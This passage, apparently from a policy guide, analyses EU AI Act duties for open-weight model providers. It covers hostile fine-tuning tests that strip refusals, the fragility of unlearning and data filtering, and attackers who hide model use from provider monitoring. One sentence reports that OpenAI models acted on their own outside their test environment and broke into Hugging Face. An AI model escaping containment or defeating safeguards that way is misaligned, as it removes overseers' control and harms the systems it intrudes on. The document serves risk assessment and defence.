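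Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back or restrict access, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

The weak point is that each provider sets its own tiers. The provider must justify them, and the AI Office sees the unredacted Framework, but the Code doesn't specify what hacking or biology score is unacceptable, so two careful providers could reach opposite decisions about equally capable models.

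### Where open release makes the assessment harder

None of these steps exempts open-weight models, and several provisions are harder to satisfy for them. Appendix 1.3.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk, including the release and distribution strategy, the model's vulnerability to people removing its guardrails, and the number and skill of malicious actors who might misuse the model. The provider therefore has to include the decision to publish in its risk assessment.

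Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match what the misusers in the provider's scenarios could get out of the model. With a hosted model, most misusers are limited to prompting, unless the provider also sells fine-tuning. With open weights, anyone with enough money can retrain the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with means comparable to the developer's own. They point out that one professional team can remove the safeguards and republish the modified model for everyone else. The provider should therefore test against the strongest group that is likely to try, even if its main worry is what novices would do.

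Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that take the release strategy into account and are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. Appendix 3.3 ties the testing of safeguards to how far the decision to accept the risks depends on them. An open-weight provider can therefore try to show either that its safeguards survive retraining or that the risks would be acceptable even if someone removed the safeguards.

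Tse and colleagues recommend a lower capability threshold for open weights than for hosted models, since the provider cannot monitor use and more people can modify the model. The reasoning is sound, but a provider should avoid counting the same danger twice. If it has already measured the model after hostile retraining, the score already includes the danger from modification. The loss of monitoring and account bans still justifies lowering the threshold, but probably by less.

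### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI used the second argument when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, before release, the company tested whether hostile fine-tuning could bring the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In OpenAI's own safety framework, High capability in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company also tested whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

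Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They simulated that attacker using OpenAI's own training methods, and produced a version of the model that almost never refused dangerous requests and versions with extra training in biology and in cybersecurity. They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High.

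In biology the extra training helped considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and trailed it on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it matched o3 on average and scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model also given web access.

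The retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. The gain on professional-level hacking puzzles was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. In five simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, completed an attack without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the High capability level in either field, and OpenAI published the weights.

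The study is a good example of what Appendix 3.2 requires, because it tested the model an attacker could make as well as the one OpenAI released. It has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Their training sets were small and had no examples of previously unknown real-world vulnerabilities, and their tools were basic, so a patient attacker might do better. They did not retrain the rival open models, which probably makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. The conclusion also depends on OpenAI's own judgement that o3 was acceptable.

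In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues (2026) knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

A provider today could not simply reuse OpenAI's reassuring cyber result. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. The institutes judged that, once someone directs it and gives it initial access, it can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block the offensive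 work. The developer of a model at K3's level can therefore no longer argue that attackers would gain next to nothing for cyber offence, and would have to show that what they gain is tolerable.

### Whether safeguards can survive download

The other argument, that the safeguards will hold, depends on measures that still work when other people run the weights. Several of the Code's examples, such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs or limiting access to vetted users, require the provider to control deployment. A provider can publish a filter alongside the model, which helps honest companies and stops some careless misuse, but anyone running a copy can switch it off.

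Refusal training does remain in the published weights, but it is fragile, as OpenAI's near-total removal of refusals showed. Researchers have tried to do better with unlearning, which aims to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model so that it is hard to relearn. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda from an international group of researchers, reports that the best such methods resist only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. A step is one small update of the weights, and an attacker with rented chips can run thousands.

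These methods are hard to compare because researchers use different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) is an attempt at a common test, covering 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. Until providers and the AI Office agree on a similar test, a Model Report's claim that a safeguard resists tampering will mean little without details of how it was tested.

The most promising results came from leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text from which they had filtered material related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning intended to teach them the missing knowledge, more than ten times as many as models given safeguards after training. Filtering did not measurably reduce their performance on unrelated tasks.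 However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that it is given, for example through a search tool.

A later paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), challenges the main finding. It reports reproducing the same apparent resistance in an unfiltered model with few resources, which suggests that the filtering itself may add little or none. The dispute is about how hard it is to retrain a filtered model to recover the missing knowledge. Neither side doubts that the model has less of that knowledge at release, which is some protection against people who will not retrain it.

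Partial filtering seems to achieve less. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without these cuts. Halving the data apparently left enough for the model to learn from.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most prominent recent case. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33 per cent on the same test, so the published version was still far better at hacking.

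The cut may also not last. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says the new model is built on the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in later training. If so, Moonshot probably removed material from that later stage and left whatever the base had already learned. The model scored 81 per cent as released, but the figure that matters under Appendix 3.2 is what it would score after an attacker had trained it on the missing material.

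On this evidence, a provider cannot yet show that any safeguard inside the weights will hold against a determined and well-funded attacker. Safeguards are still worth including, because most people who misuse models are neither determined nor well-funded, and the standard in Measure 5.1 is appropriate measures, not perfect ones. But a decision to accept the risk is poorly supported if it depends on the safeguards surviving. For a highly capable model, the safer course is to assess the risk as if the safeguards had been removed.

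### Similarly safe or safer models

The full assessment is a lot of work for a developer whose model is well behind the leading models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter say they wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. The Code requires less work for a "similarly safe or safer model", meaning one that is no riskier than a reference model already assessed.

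The provider makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, and the new model must pass three tests:

- the provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario for it;
- on relevant, up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks, all its scores are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin;
- it has no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

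If a model passes, its provider does not have to find outside evaluators for that risk before release or give them free access afterwards. The provider may also be able to skip publishing a summary of its Model Report and some routine updates. It must still assess the model and send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison.

The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment with a Model Report at the AI Office. The provider must also know the model well enough. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models and for others where the provider has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights. Open weights supply only part of that information, since a rival's download page rarely includes details of how the developer trained the model or its safety test results. A provider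 can use another company's open model as the reference, but it would have to allow a wider safety margin for what it does not know.

If a provider publishes the weights of a model it already hosts and uses the hosted version as the reference, the benchmark scores would be identical, but the published version would probably fail the other two tests. People who have the weights can retrain them, which is a new scenario, and the safeguards that ran on the provider's servers no longer apply.

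The benchmark test can also miss risks that the chosen benchmarks don't measure. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including several that developers commonly report, by the abilities and tendencies the Code lists. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, which are central to loss of control. A provider that relied on those six benchmarks could pass the test for loss of control without measuring any of the three. This would not be proper compliance, because the Code asks for relevant benchmarks, but the AI Office would have to look closely to notice.

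### When comparable weights are already public

Developers often defend an open release by arguing that it adds little risk. If people can already download an equally capable model, someone who wants to misuse one gains almost nothing from another, and withholding it would deprive researchers and businesses of its benefits without preventing harm. OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss concerned this added risk, and on most of its biology tests another open model already scored at or near the same level.

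The Code accepts this reasoning outright in only one place. Its security commitment does not require a provider to protect a model against theft if a more capable model has public weights. Elsewhere, the reasoning can affect the risk estimate, because the Code describes biological and cyber risks partly as significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors, and a new model cannot lower those barriers much if they are already low. But a model stays in its tier even if a rival has published a similar model, because the tiers measure what the model itself can do.

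The main objection to this comparison is that each release becomes the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases in risk can add up to one that nobody would have approved at once. Wallace and colleagues make this point about their own method and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

CAISI's figures show how this could happen. They include scores on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications.

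| Open-weight model | Released | CVE-Bench score | Gain over the previous best in this table |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 26.7 | n/a |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 36.0 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | 42.2 | 6.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 50.5 | 8.3 |

A rule that allowed any gain of less than ten points would have approved every release after the first, even though those releases together nearly doubled the score. Comparing a new model only with the latest open model is therefore not enough for a provider to decide when to stop releasing weights. The table does not show that any of these releases caused harm, and all four models still scored below closed models such as GPT-5, which scored 65.6.

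The argument also assumes that a public model is equally available to everyone. CAISI found that, a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5 per cent as many downloads from the repository Hugging Face as gpt-oss had at the same age. A well-known developer that publishes a model no better than an obscure one may still give many more people the same ability, and the Code treats the number of users as a source of risk.

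The added-risk argument is therefore strongest for a model that is clearly behind others already public and widely used, and weak for one that sets a new high among open models, as Kimi K3 did when it reached step 17 of the simulated attack. The previous best, GLM-5.2, had averaged step 11. A provider can guard against the ratchet by comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as the open models available when it wrote its Framework, and by keeping its tiers unchanged when competitors release stronger models.

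### The choices

If the risks are acceptable with the safeguards removed, the provider can publish the full weights. It should also publish the test results that outside researchers need to check its reasoning, apart from details that would help an attacker.

A provider that is less sure about publishing the weights can open access in stages. The Code lists this as a safeguard and mentions withholding the weights at first. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and gave selected security partners access first. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also opened a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. It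 quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

Staging gives defenders time to repair the flaws the model can find, and gives the provider test results while it can still cancel publication. Two weeks is short for either purpose. It is half the 20 business days that are appropriate for most evaluations under the Code, and volunteers who maintain open-source software would struggle to fix thousands of flaws in that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models.

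A provider in the EU that offers a hosted version of its model before publishing the weights should plan for two decisions. Offering the hosted version already places the model on the market, so the Model Report is due then. Publishing the weights later changes the release strategy and lets others retrain the model, so the provider has to update its assessment before the upload.

The provider can also publish a reduced version, either a smaller model or one with some dangerous knowledge missing, and keep the stronger one on its own servers. It has to test the reduced version against retraining too, because if an attacker can cheaply restore the missing ability, the provider has in effect published the full model. Reducing a model's hacking skills also hurts defenders, who use those skills to find flaws in their own systems. Some researchers are trying to confine selected abilities to separate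 modules that a developer could leave out at release, but Tse and colleagues note that this has worked only at small scale.

If none of this makes the risks acceptable, a signatory must withhold the weights. It may still offer the model through its own interface if monitoring, filters and account bans make the risks of that use acceptable. Customers then cannot run the model on their own machines, and outside researchers lose the access that some safety research needs.

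Competition will make this choice hard. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could do minimal evaluation and then freely publish a model that another had judged too dangerous to open. The Act reduces this difference in Europe by requiring every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess it and answer to the AI Office. Measure 4.2 makes no exception for a provider that expects a rival to publish first.

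## Duties that continue after publication and their deadlines

After a provider publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk, it no longer has to protect them from theft. Almost all its other duties continue, and its duty to give outside evaluators access begins on the day of publication.

| Duty | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Protecting the weights from theft (Code) | Ends for the published version |
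| Cybersecurity, Article 55(1)(d) | Continues for what the provider still controls |
| Free access for outside evaluators (Code) | Begins, and the public download covers part of it |
| Model Report (Code) | Needs an update when its reasoning no longer holds, and normally every six months for the provider's strongest models |
| Framework (Code) | Needs a fresh assessment at least once a year |
| Technical documentation, Article 53 | Must stay up to date |
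| Monitoring and incident reporting | Continue, with far less information |

### Where the Code's security commitment ends

Under Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories protect their models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Among other things, they keep a register of every device that holds a copy of the weights, encrypt the copies, and run background checks on staff who can access them. The commitment lasts until the weights are publicly available for download or the provider has securely deleted them.

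Protection ends only for the version that the provider published. The Code's glossary defines "model" as a single version wherever the Code compares models, and gives Commitment 6 as an example. The clause on when protection ends does not compare models, but any other reading would let a provider publish a weak version and stop protecting a strong one.

Many providers will have stronger, unreleased versions of their models to protect, such as the copies of gpt-oss that OpenAI retrained for its worst-case tests. A signatory that runs similar tests must keep protecting those copies after release or securely delete them. It must also protect the next version of the model until it uploads that version.

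The Code's exemption for models inferior to one with public weights is much broader. One open release frees every less capable model from the security commitment, including other companies' closed models, on the reasoning that a thief would gain nothing he could not download. When Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026, signatories with weaker closed models no longer had to protect them under the Code.

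Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, according to Epoch AI's figures, so a closed model that led the field at launch could fall outside the commitment within a year. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes the same exemption in its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), so developers who copy the template will adopt it.

The Code does not define "inferior". A closed model might be worse than Kimi K3 at hacking but better at biology, so stealing it would give the thief something new. The commitment exists to keep the risk from theft acceptable, so the safer reading is that a model is exempt only if one public model outperforms it in every area of systemic risk. The public model probably must also have systemic risk, because the glossary defines "model" that way. On that reading, a strong open model trained below the compute threshold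 would not exempt any other model unless the Commission designated it.

### What cybersecurity still covers

The cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d) continues after publication. The article, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115 adds that this protection should last, "if appropriate", for the model's entire lifecycle, which in the European Commission's view includes the time when the model is available and in use. The words "adequate" and "if appropriate" allow a provider to drop measures that no longer achieve anything, such as keeping public weights secret, but not the duty as a whole.

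The provider can still protect the official files from tampering. People may download them for years, and an attacker who took over the provider's repository account could replace them with a model that has a hidden flaw, or add malicious code. The provider can require strong authentication for the account and limit who may upload. It can also publish each file's checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, on a separate website. Users can then compare it with the checksum of their own copy to see whether anyone has altered the file.

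Model repositories are a realistic target for attacks. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models, acting on their own outside their test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, the repository that many open-weight developers use. The article does not mention any altered model files.

The cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d) also covers the provider's own servers. If the provider hosts the published model for customers, an intruder could switch off its filters or monitoring. The Code's security commitment no longer applies to the published version, so a signatory could fully comply with the Code and still leave its hosted service badly protected. It would then struggle to explain to the AI Office how it met this duty.

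### Free access for outside evaluators

Under Measure 3.5, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators adequate free access to the model after release, unless it counts as similarly safe for the risk in question. The access covers:

- the most capable version on the market for that risk;
- its chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as one trained not to refuse requests, if the provider has one.

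The Code lists a public download among the ways to provide this access. For the published version, a download works well, and in some respects better than a hosted service, because evaluators can read all the reasoning text, examine the model's internal workings and run any test they like without the provider watching.

The download does not include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards unless the provider publishes that too. A signatory that has tested its model against hostile retraining will often have such a version. Evaluators could remove the refusals themselves, but this takes time and money, and a clumsy attempt may damage the model and make it look less dangerous than it is. It would be better for the provider to give selected evaluators private access to its own version.

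A free download is also of little use to an evaluator who cannot run the model. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each, so the weights alone would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Few university groups have that much hardware to spare. The Code requires "adequate" access and allows public download only "as appropriate", so a provider of a very large model should also offer evaluators free use of a hosted copy. It must do so if its hosted service runs a more capable version than the one it published.

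Signatories must publish the criteria they use to choose evaluators, and may set different criteria for the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and normally may not hold back an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days. They must also not retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who act responsibly. Without this last rule, a provider whose open-weight licence forbids removing the safeguards could sue an evaluator who had removed them to test the model.

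Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition on responsible AI, calls for stronger legal protection for evaluators and more detailed guidance on testing after release in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. The Commission has said it will take into account that the field of external evaluators is still young and its methods may be inconsistent. A provider could rely on that statement if it invited applications and found few qualified evaluators, but not if it never published its criteria.

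### When the Model Report needs an update

Under Measure 7.6, the provider must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. The Code gives five examples:

- a condition has come about that the provider itself listed as one that would invalidate the justification;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training, more tools or more computing power;
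- people use the model, or build it into systems, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- new test methods or other developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

Most of these events can happen without any action by the provider. A "similar" model can belong to another company, so a provider may have to update its own report after an incident with a competitor's open model of about the same ability.

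The provider has some influence over the first ground because it writes the conditions. For open weights, it should choose conditions that people outside the company can observe, such as a public derivative exceeding a stated score on a hacking test, or a new method that easily restores knowledge the provider had filtered out. A rise in banned accounts, for example, would be a useless condition because the provider cannot ban users of downloaded copies.

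The provider must finish updating its report within a reasonable time after learning of the grounds for the update. If the provider itself changes the model, for example by training it further, and plans to publish the result, it must finish the full assessment and the updated report before publishing. In either case, it must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days after confirming it.

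Signatories must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model among their most capable on the market. They can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe for every risk. If a provider relied on a reference model that later loses its status as safe, it has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

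A developer that publishes a more capable model every few months may never have to make a routine update for its older models, because they soon stop being among its most capable. The five grounds for an update still apply to the older models.

### Whether other people's tools change a model's affordances

Affordances are what a model's surroundings allow it to do, which depends on factors such as its access to tools and computing power. A published model file does not change, but other people keep building better software around it, including agent programs that let the model browse, write code and run commands. They can also give it more computing power so that it reasons for longer. If this counts as a change in affordances, the provider can no longer rely on the first ground for skipping the six-month update.

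The Code's wording favours counting added tools or computing power as a change even when someone other than the provider supplies them. Measure 7.6 gives "access to additional tools" and "increase in inference compute" as examples of change, without limiting them to what the provider supplies. The glossary defines use of a model as use by the signatory or by others, and the recitals call on providers to consider, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the software around a model and the computing power available to it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise reads the Code as requiring providers to test models as people integrate them in practice.

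However, Measure 7.6 lists changes in use and integration as a separate ground, which suggests that "affordances" means something else, perhaps what the provider itself has built in. The six-month exemption mentions affordances but not use or integration. If every outside improvement counted as a change in affordances, the exemption would also be of no use for open weights, because outside developers are always releasing better tools, while a closed provider that left its service unchanged could still use it.

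Reasonable lawyers could disagree here. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, says that many of the most consequential provisions allow more than one reasonable interpretation. One way to choose between interpretations is to consider the wording, the surrounding text and the purpose, together with general principles of EU law such as proportionality, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) does for a different commitment.

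This method suggests a middle reading, in which an unchanged model's affordances change when the tools or computing power available to its users go materially beyond what the provider assumed in its last assessment. The update is meant to catch new danger, so it should not matter who built the tool that created the danger. Proportionality, however, weighs against a full reassessment for every small improvement.

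Take the threshold of 60 and the margin of 10 from the earlier hacking example, and a model that scored 40 at release with the best public agent software. Six months later the provider repeats the test on the same weights with newer software:

- If the model scores 42, little has changed and the provider can reasonably skip the update.
- If it scores 55, the total with the margin is 65, which is above the threshold. The provider must update the report whatever "affordances" means, because the old assessment was materially inaccurate.
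- If it scores 48, the total is 58. The tier is still out of reach, but the model can do clearly more than the report states. Only here does the interpretation decide the outcome, and on the middle reading an update is probably due.

The provider has to repeat the test to know which case it is in. The Code already requires lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points that the provider sets in its Framework. METR's template sets a trigger point before the developer gives a model new tools. An open-weight provider cannot test before strangers give its model new tools, so it needs other triggers, such as a fixed date every three months and the release of any widely used agent program.

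The AI Office could settle the question with short guidance. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter asked the Office to keep explaining how to comply as circumstances change. Until the Office issues guidance on this question, a provider that relies on the excuse should record its interpretation and its test results.

### Framework reviews and record keeping

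The Framework covers all of a provider's models, and the provider must assess it at least every 12 months, counting from the day it placed the model on the market. The provider checks whether the Framework still suits its models, including those it expects to release over the next year, and whether it has followed the Framework. It must do the assessment sooner if it has reason to think the Framework no longer works. For open weights, one such reason would be a newly published, cheap way to remove safeguards the provider had relied on. The provider must give the AI Office any updated Framework, with a list of the changes, within five business days of confirming it.

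The documentation duties in Article 53 also continue throughout the model's lifecycle. Signatories to the Code commit in its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) to complete the documentation by release and keep it up to date. A provider that learns of a new limitation after release should add it to the documentation that accompanies the weights.

Signatories must keep detailed records of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. These records also cover how other companies have built the model into their systems, as far as the provider knows, though providers of open-weight models may know little about this. Records of serious incidents must be kept for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later.

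The ten-year retention period appears to run from a model's first release, because the provider's later versions count as the same model. A version released in the ninth year could then have a retention period of only one year. Ten years is a minimum, and a careful provider would count from its latest version.

### A calendar for weights published on 1 February 2027

The dates below are for a signatory that uploads a new model's weights on Monday 1 February 2027 and has not offered the model in the EU before. If it had already hosted the model for customers, the periods would run from the start of that service.

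| Date | What is due | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2027 | Framework confirmed, at the latest | 1.1 |
| 25 January 2027 | AI Office has the unredacted Framework, if the provider confirmed it on 18 January | 1.4 |
| 1 February 2027 | AI Office has the Model Report, documentation is complete, and evaluators' access begins | 7.7, 3.5 |
| 22 February 2027 | Full Model Report, if the provider may deliver it late | 7.7 |
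| 1 August 2027 | Updated Model Report, unless the provider has an excuse | 7.6 |
| 1 February 2028 | Framework assessment | 1.3 |
| 1 February 2037 | End of the minimum period for keeping the model's records | 10.1 |

The Framework is often due much earlier than 18 January, because the provider must also confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and the earlier deadline applies. A developer that notified on 1 September 2026, before its training run, would have had to confirm its Framework by 29 September. The January date matters only if the provider notified on or after 21 December.

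A provider may deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late only if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith. The provider must also send an interim report without delay, containing its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape.

The August update must reflect a full reassessment, although the provider can reuse any parts that are still valid. As 1 August 2027 is a Sunday, the provider should aim for Friday 30 July. If it has to repeat evaluations that take 20 business days, it must start them by 2 July, or earlier to leave time to write the report. Any of the five grounds for an update could require a new report sooner.

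### Weights published before August 2025

Under Article 111(3), providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. The clearest open-weight example is Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, published in 2024.

The later deadline covers the model throughout its lifecycle, according to section 5.3 of the Commission's guidelines. So if Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B further and released the result in 2026, that version would appear to have the same deadline, whereas a model from a new pre-training run would have to comply immediately.

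*Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, applies the later deadline to a model modified by another company if both the original and the modified version were on the market before 2 August 2025. A company that modified Llama heavily enough in 2026 to become the provider of the modified version probably could not use that deadline. Under the one-third rule, the modification would take about 1.3×10^25 FLOP.

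Meta must notify the Commission about Llama 3.1-405B and comply in full with Articles 53, 54 and 55 by 2 August 2027, including the duties on documentation, risk assessment and incident reporting. The cybersecurity duty covers the official files and any unreleased versions.

The Code's deadlines do not fit a model released in 2024, because its provider can no longer confirm a Framework two weeks before release. A provider that follows the Code should instead have its Framework and Model Report ready by the August 2027 deadline. The ten-year period for keeping records started with the release and ends in 2034. The evaluation should use current tools and fine-tuning methods, because people will use these on the copies that still exist.

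Besides the relief from retraining and from recovering lost training data, Section 5.3 includes an offer from the AI Office to help providers of older models prepare. The Commission also promises particular consideration for companies that had not placed a model with systemic risk on the market before August 2025, but Meta does not qualify because it had already released Llama 3.1-405B. None of these allowances excuses a provider from assessing the risks of an older model.

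Meta's best chance of reducing its duties is to argue that the model, about three years old by 2027, is no longer among the most advanced. If the Commission agreed, the Article 55 duties would no longer apply, but the documentation duties would remain because Meta's licence sets a user threshold. Meta should notify the Commission well before the August 2027 deadline if it wants an answer by then.

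## Monitoring a model that runs on other people's computers

Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to monitor a model after they place it on the market, and makes no exception for published weights. The provider must gather information about the model's capabilities, tendencies, affordances and effects to check whether a risk it accepted has become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. It must also use its best efforts to gather evidence for its Framework's forecast of when it will have a model beyond the highest risk tier that any of its models has reached.

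A provider that publishes a model's weights can still study its capabilities, tendencies and affordances, because the provider can download and test any public derivative or agent program. It can learn much less about the model's effects, because these depend on what people do with copies it cannot see.

The Code lists eleven example monitoring methods and asks signatories to take them into account, but does not require them to use them all. Özcan and colleagues read the Code as steering open-weight developers towards safeguards before release, because misuse is hard to monitor afterwards. Those safeguards probably do matter more than later monitoring. But nine of the eleven methods can be used without controlling deployment, so a provider without access to logs is not excused from monitoring.

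### What each method shows

| Method in the Code | Where it works | Signal | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-user feedback | Any copy | Faults and unexpected behaviour | Staff to read it | People who use the model for harm |
| Anonymous reporting channels; incident forms | Any copy | Specific harms, sometimes from insiders | Staff to check each report | Victims who do not know which model was involved |
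| Bug bounties | Any copy | New ways to defeat safeguards | Payments and expert review | People who would rather use or sell a flaw |
| Community evaluations and leaderboards | Any copy | Abilities of the model and its derivatives | Low | Private derivatives and untested abilities |
| Dialogue with affected groups | Any copy | Harms that build up slowly | Senior staff time | Groups nobody thought to ask |
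| Searches of software repositories, malware, forums and social media | Any copy | Tools and attacks that name the model | Skilled analysts or a paid service | Private use, and attacks that leave no trace of the model |
| Support for outside research | Any copy | Careful tests the provider did not think of | Grants, computing power, staff | Slow, and limited to what interests researchers |
| Information on breaches of use restrictions | Any copy, if the licence has restrictions | Products that openly break the terms | Legal and investigative work | Hidden users |
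| Logging and metadata analysis | The provider's own service | What people ask for and receive | Storage, privacy safeguards, analysts | Every downloaded copy |
| Watching aspects hidden from outsiders, such as reasoning text | Example excludes downloadable models | n/a | n/a | n/a |

The Code's example of hidden reasoning does not cover downloadable models, because any user can read their reasoning. The provider still knows things that users don't, such as what is in the training data. If a user reports that the model gives accurate instructions for making a toxin, the provider can search that data to find out whether the model learned them there.

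Some monitoring methods, such as bug bounties, need adapting to open weights. On a hosted service, a bounty typically pays for a prompt that gets past the safeguards, and the provider then blocks it. The provider can't block prompts on downloaded copies, so it would do better to pay for evidence that could change its risk assessment, such as a cheap way to restore knowledge it filtered out of the training data. It should receive these submissions privately, since publishing them would help attackers.

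A reporting channel works only if people can find it. A fraud victim may never learn which model wrote the messages, and a company that built a product on a derivative may know only the derivative's name. The provider can put the reporting address in the documentation and in the files distributed with the weights, though people who repackage the model may leave it out. Smaller providers can ask the AI Office for support or resources for all of Measure 3.5, and it may provide them.

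### What the provider's own service shows

Many open-weight developers also sell hosted access to their models. If a signatory provides an AI system that uses its own model, such as a chatbot, the Code requires it to monitor the model in that system. It is less clear whether this covers an API that gives customers the model without a finished product. Even so, a provider that ignored its API logs would struggle to describe its monitoring as appropriate.

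Providers can learn a lot about misuse from logs. Anthropic (2026), which keeps its models on its own servers or those of its partners, describes in its September threat report a series of cyber operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals that it identified and disrupted over six months. It also tries to estimate how much more harm the attackers caused with AI than they could have caused without it, which requires seeing their requests and the model's responses. An open-weight provider can do this only for its own service, although it can use other companies' findings as evidence of what people do with similar models.

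The users of a hosted service are also not a representative sample of a model's users, because those with the most to hide have a reason to run their own copy. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a group with suspected links to China, of breaking into cloud accounts and setting up an open-weight model there, which kept its requests out of sight of AI providers. Ticong (2026) notes in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* that this also made the victims pay for the computing power.

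Some attackers use the hosted version even when they could download the weights. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a 2026 case in which the attacker ran an autonomous hacking agent on a DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's own interface. A developer's logs are therefore useful for learning what kinds of misuse people attempt, but they are poor evidence of how common each kind is. If 20 of a developer's 100,000 account holders asked for help with break-ins, the developer could not assume the same rate among people who downloaded the weights.

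### Counting derivatives from outside

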